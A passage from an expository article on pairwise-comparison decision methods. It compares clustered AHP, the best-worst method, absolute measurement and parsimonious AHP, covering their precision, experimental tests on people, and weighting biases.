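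Ishizaka applies this to twelve suppliers, A to L. On quality, A was nine times as good as F, so A to F formed one cluster and F to L the next. The two clusters required 15 + 21 = 36 comparisons, instead of the 66 needed to compare every pair. F's priority was 0.029 in the first cluster and 0.311 in the second, so dividing every priority in the second cluster by 0.311/0.029, or about 10.7, put all twelve suppliers on one scale. For quality, cost and punctual delivery combined, the method required 102 comparisons instead of 198.

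Linking two clusters also raises the highest ratio the scale can express from 9 to 9 × 9 = 81. But Ishizaka warns that errors in comparisons with the pivot spread to the whole cluster. If F's score in the first cluster should have been 0.035 instead of 0.029, the scores of all six suppliers below it should have been about 20 percent higher too. Closing a cluster at 9 makes such errors more likely, because an answer of 9 can stand for any ratio of 9 or more.

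### The best–worst method

Rezaei (2015), in *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method*, proposed using two reference items. The person first picks the best and worst items, then compares the best with each of the others, and each of the others with the worst. For n items, this takes 2n − 3 comparisons: n − 2 between the best and the remaining items, n − 2 between the remaining items and the worst, and one between the best and the worst.

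The original version chooses the weights that minimize the largest gap between an answer and the corresponding ratio of weights. Suppose someone judges the best item to be twice as important as a middle one, the middle one three times as important as the worst, and the best eight times as important as the worst. The first two answers imply that the third should be 6. The method gives ratios of 2.32, 3.32 and 7.68, each 0.32 away from the answer. This gap is 16 percent of the smallest answer but only 4 percent of the largest. The geometric mean method would miss all three answers by the same factor, 1.10.

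*Best-Worst Method* (Rezaei, 2026) reviews later versions of the method, including one that measures the gaps as factors. The original version can have several equally good solutions when the answers are inconsistent. A linear version, probably the most widely used, usually has only one. Analysts can also treat the answers as an incomplete matrix and apply the geometric mean method.

Consistency is easy to check because each ordinary item forms one triad with the best and worst items. Software can multiply the two answers about that item, compare the product with the direct answer for best against worst, and flag a contradiction immediately.

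Rezaei also argues, citing several experiments, that using two reference items counteracts anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first value one considers. People underrate the other items when comparing them with the best and overrate them when comparing them with the worst, so the two biases should balance. However, they balance only partly. Suppose an item is half as important as the best and twice as important as the worst, but a person exaggerates every ratio by 20 percent, answering 2.4 for the best over the item, 2.4 for the item over the worst and 4.8 for the best over the worst. The original method correctly places the item midway between the other two in ratio terms, but makes the best 2.2 times as important as the item instead of twice.

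### How precise are the shortcuts?

Making fewer comparisons reduces precision, and the size of the loss depends on which items one wants to tell apart. For example, 31 items fit into five chained clusters of seven because each pair of neighbouring clusters shares one pivot (5 × 7 − 4 = 31). The table gives the largest effective resistance between two ordinary items, which is the variance of their estimated log-ratio divided by the error variance of one answer. The last column assumes that answers are typically off by a factor of 1.5.

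| Method | Comparisons | Time at 36 seconds each | Largest resistance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 465 | 4 hours 39 minutes | 0.06 | factor of 1.11 |
| Five chained clusters | 105 | 63 minutes | 1.43 | factor of 1.62 |
| Best–worst | 59 | 35 minutes | 1 | factor of 1.50 |

When all pairs are compared, the resistance between any two items is 2/31. In the best–worst method, it is 1 between any two ordinary items, because two routes link them, one through the best item and one through the worst. In a cluster of seven, the resistance between any two items is 2/7. A route from one end of the chain to the other crosses five clusters, so its resistance is 5 × 2/7 = 10/7.

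The chain's largest errors, which make it look like the least precise method, affect items at opposite ends of the list. These items usually differ too much for an error of a factor of 1.62 to reverse their order. Close rivals are normally in the same cluster, where the typical error is a factor of 1.24. If one item is really 1.3 times as good as another, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is about 11 percent within a cluster, 26 percent for two ordinary items in the best–worst method, and less than 1 percent with all pairs. The chain has this advantage over the best–worst method only if the initial rough ranking put the two rivals in the same cluster. Errors across the chain can also distort the overall scores when there are several criteria, even if they don't change the order under each criterion.

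The best–worst method estimates its two reference items more precisely. The resistance between the best item and an ordinary one is 0.52, which gives a typical error of a factor of 1.34. This suits decisions where only the winner matters, though adaptive questioning has the same aim.

Neither the best–worst method nor a chain of clusters is practical for hundreds of items. With 300 items, the best–worst method takes 597 comparisons, or about six hours, for each criterion. A chain of clusters of seven takes about 1,050 comparisons, and the typical error between items at opposite ends of the chain grows to a factor of 4.6.

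### Rating against standard grades

Absolute measurement, which Saaty developed for such cases, has people compare grades instead of options:

1. Define a set of grades for each criterion, such as excellent, good, average, poor and very poor.
2. Compare the grades in pairs and calculate a priority for each.
3. Give every option a grade under every criterion.
4. Multiply the priority of each grade by the weight of its criterion and add up the results for each option.

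Comparing five grades in pairs takes ten comparisons per criterion. The example with 21 options and nine criteria therefore requires 90 of these comparisons and 189 grade assignments. Adding 100 options would require 900 more grade assignments but no new comparisons. *Absolute and relative measurement with the AHP* (Saaty, 1986) uses the most livable cities in the United States as an example.

The method also avoids rank reversal. An option's score depends only on its own grades, so adding a copy of another option can't change it. In her 1987 article *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Rozann Saaty recommends absolute measurement when the number and priority of the other options should have no influence on the decision.

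Grading options loses detail, because two options with the same grade tie on that criterion. If each grade is worth 1.6 times the one below it, an option at the edge of its grade is over- or undervalued by a factor of up to about 1.26. More grades would make the steps smaller, but Miller's limit of about six or seven categories does apply here, since people are judging one thing at a time. Clear descriptions of each grade may help by giving raters something to compare the option with. Users can also compare the highest-rated options in pairs.

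### Parsimonious AHP

Abastante and colleagues' own method, parsimonious AHP, replaces the grades with a numerical rating and corrects it with a few comparisons. For each criterion, it has five steps:

1. The person rates every item on a common scale, for example from 0 to 100.
2. The person and the analyst choose a few reference ratings spread along the scale.
3. The person compares the reference items in pairs, and AHP calculates their priorities.
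4. The analyst checks the consistency ratio (CR) and whether the priorities put the reference items in the same order as the ratings. The person can revise either.
5. The other items get their priorities by interpolation.

If an item's rating r lies between the reference ratings γ_1 and γ_2, which have priorities u_1 and u_2, its priority is:

u = u_1 + (u_2 − u_1) × (r − γ_1)/(γ_2 − γ_1)

In Abastante and colleagues' example, a person estimates the areas of ten shapes, given that shape A has an area of 1. The person rates C at 8.5 and G at 5, but judges G to be five times as large as C. The CR is 0.16, and the priorities contradict the ratings. After the person corrects two comparisons, the CR falls to 0.09, and the corrected areas of G and C are 13.9 and 15.0. Shape F's rating of 6.5 is between those of G and C, so interpolation gives it an area of 13.9 + (15.0 − 13.9) × 1.5/3.5, or about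 14.4.

The same example shows that a small change in rating can produce a large change in the corrected area, which is a weakness. Shape E, rated 4, has a corrected area of 3.0, while G, rated 5, has one of 13.9. The line between them is so steep that raising a rating from 4.4 to 4.6 increases the area from 7.4 to 9.5. An extra reference item in that range would help, but the analyst has to notice that it is needed.

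If measurements already exist, the person can skip the ratings. Abastante and colleagues describe a school choosing one of 20 students for a scholarship based on their marks in mathematics, physics and literature. The head compares only the marks 18, 22, 26 and 30 under each subject, and then the three subjects, which takes 21 comparisons instead of 573. In mathematics, the most important subject, a mark of 30 is worth three times as much as a 26. The scholarship goes to a student with 30 in mathematics and literature but only 20 in physics.

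Corrente, Greco and Rezaei (2024), in *Better decisions with less cognitive load*, use the best–worst method for the reference items instead of comparing every pair. With 31 items and five references, both this approach and parsimonious AHP take 31 ratings, but this approach takes seven comparisons instead of ten.

### Tests on people

Abastante and colleagues tested their method on 98 students in Catania, who estimated the areas of the ten shapes. One group compared all 45 pairs. The other rated nine shapes against the tenth and compared five reference shapes in pairs, which took 19 answers. The average squared error was 12.28 with full AHP and 11.33 with the parsimonious version. Errors varied widely within each group, and the difference between the averages is only about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The result still suggests that 19 answers can be about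 as accurate as 45.

When the researchers dropped everyone with a CR above 0.1, the error fell to 11.72 for full AHP and 7.55 for the new method. The new method's error fell to 7.15 when they also dropped people whose priorities and ratings gave different orders. These figures are harder to interpret because one group had to pass the consistency test with ten shapes and the other with five, so the test may have removed different kinds of people. The published results don't include the error of the direct ratings alone, so readers can't tell how much the comparisons improved the ratings.

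Corrente and colleagues had 182 students estimate the areas of ten European countries, from Slovenia to Spain. Of these, 95 made 17 comparisons each using the plain best–worst method. The other 87 used the parsimonious version, which also required 17 answers (ten ratings and seven comparisons). After the researchers removed inconsistent questionnaires, the average squared error was 51.81 for the plain method and 25.35 for the parsimonious one. The students came from two courses, and the error was about twice as large with the plain method in both.

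Most of this error came from a single country. The largest error for any country averaged 19.8 in the group using the plain method and 14.5 in the group using the parsimonious version, and its square accounts for at least three quarters of the total in both. That country was almost certainly Spain, which is about 25 times as large as Slovenia, far beyond the scale's limit of 9. If so, the plain method made Spain about five times as large as Slovenia, and the parsimonious version about ten times. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when items are too unequal for the scale. The researchers also used the true areas to choose well-spaced reference countries, which nobody could do with preferences.

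In a 2015 article, Rezaei compared the best–worst method with full AHP in a choice of mobile phones. The best–worst method did significantly better on all four measures: the CR, the number of answers the weights violated, their total deviation from the answers, and a measure called conformity. The first three favour a shorter questionnaire because its answers have fewer chances to contradict each other. With six criteria, best–worst has four surplus comparisons and a full matrix has ten. Good results on these measures don't show that the weights are closer to what people want. In the simulations by Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues described earlier, using the best and worst items as references worked no better than using two random ones.

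### When the stated best item loses

The best–worst method can also rank another item above the one the person named as best. In a six-item example from Csató and Bozóki, the person names item 1 as the best and item 6 as the worst, and rates item 1 twice as good as each of the others. The person also rates items 3, 4 and 5 twice as good as item 6, and item 2 nine times as good as item 6. The geometric mean method then gives item 2 a priority of 0.278 and item 1 a priority of 0.265. This happens because the comparisons with item 6 imply that item 2 is 4.5 times as good as item 1, which outweighs the person's direct answer that item 2 is half as good.

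With six items and whole-number answers from 2 to 9, the stated best item fails to come first, or the stated worst fails to come last, in only 56 of the 134,217,728 possible sets of answers. This count treats all sets as equally likely, so it doesn't show how often this happens among real users. It also leaves out people who rate another item as equal to the best.

The example contains an obvious mistake, since the gap between the best and worst items should be at least as large as any other. Csató and Bozóki report a proof that, if the answers respect this rule and are whole numbers from 2 to 9, the problem can't occur with up to 26 items. For longer lists, keeping every answer at 8 or below is enough to prevent it. Software can prevent the problem by asking people to compare the best and worst items first, then querying any later answer that is stronger than that one.

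### How grouping changes the weights

People usually arrange long lists of criteria in a hierarchy instead of a chain, but *Consistent Clustering of Elements in Large Pairwise Comparison Matrices* points out that the right grouping may not be clear beforehand. The grouping can also affect the weights.

Suppose cost, quality and service are equally important, and an analyst replaces quality with durability, comfort and appearance. If people give the five criteria similar weights, the total for quality rises from 33 to 60 percent, although nobody has decided that quality matters more. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt studied this splitting effect in 1988, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen have also studied it. Rezaei says it is a particular problem when people weight all the detailed criteria without a hierarchy. He also describes an equalizing bias, the tendency to give all criteria nearly the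 same weight.

A hierarchy limits the splitting effect. If durability, comfort and appearance are sub-criteria of quality, they share the weight given to quality, and adding more sub-criteria doesn't directly increase that weight. People may still judge quality more important at the top level because they have seen it described in detail.

The equalizing bias can also cause the opposite error in a hierarchy. If an analyst splits ten criteria into groups of two and eight, and people rate the two groups as equally important, each criterion in the small group gets 25 percent of the total weight on average, and each in the large group gets about 6 percent. Abastante and colleagues add that people are used to comparing single options and may find groups harder to compare.

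Rezaei argues that having to name the best and worst criteria counteracts both biases, and cites an experiment in support. But the method doesn't show whether an analyst has split one concern into three criteria but kept another as one. A more direct check is to compare a few sub-criteria from different groups, such as durability with a sub-criterion of service, and see whether the answers agree with the weights from the hierarchy. If they disagree, the person can decide whether the comparison of the groups or of the sub-criteria was wrong.
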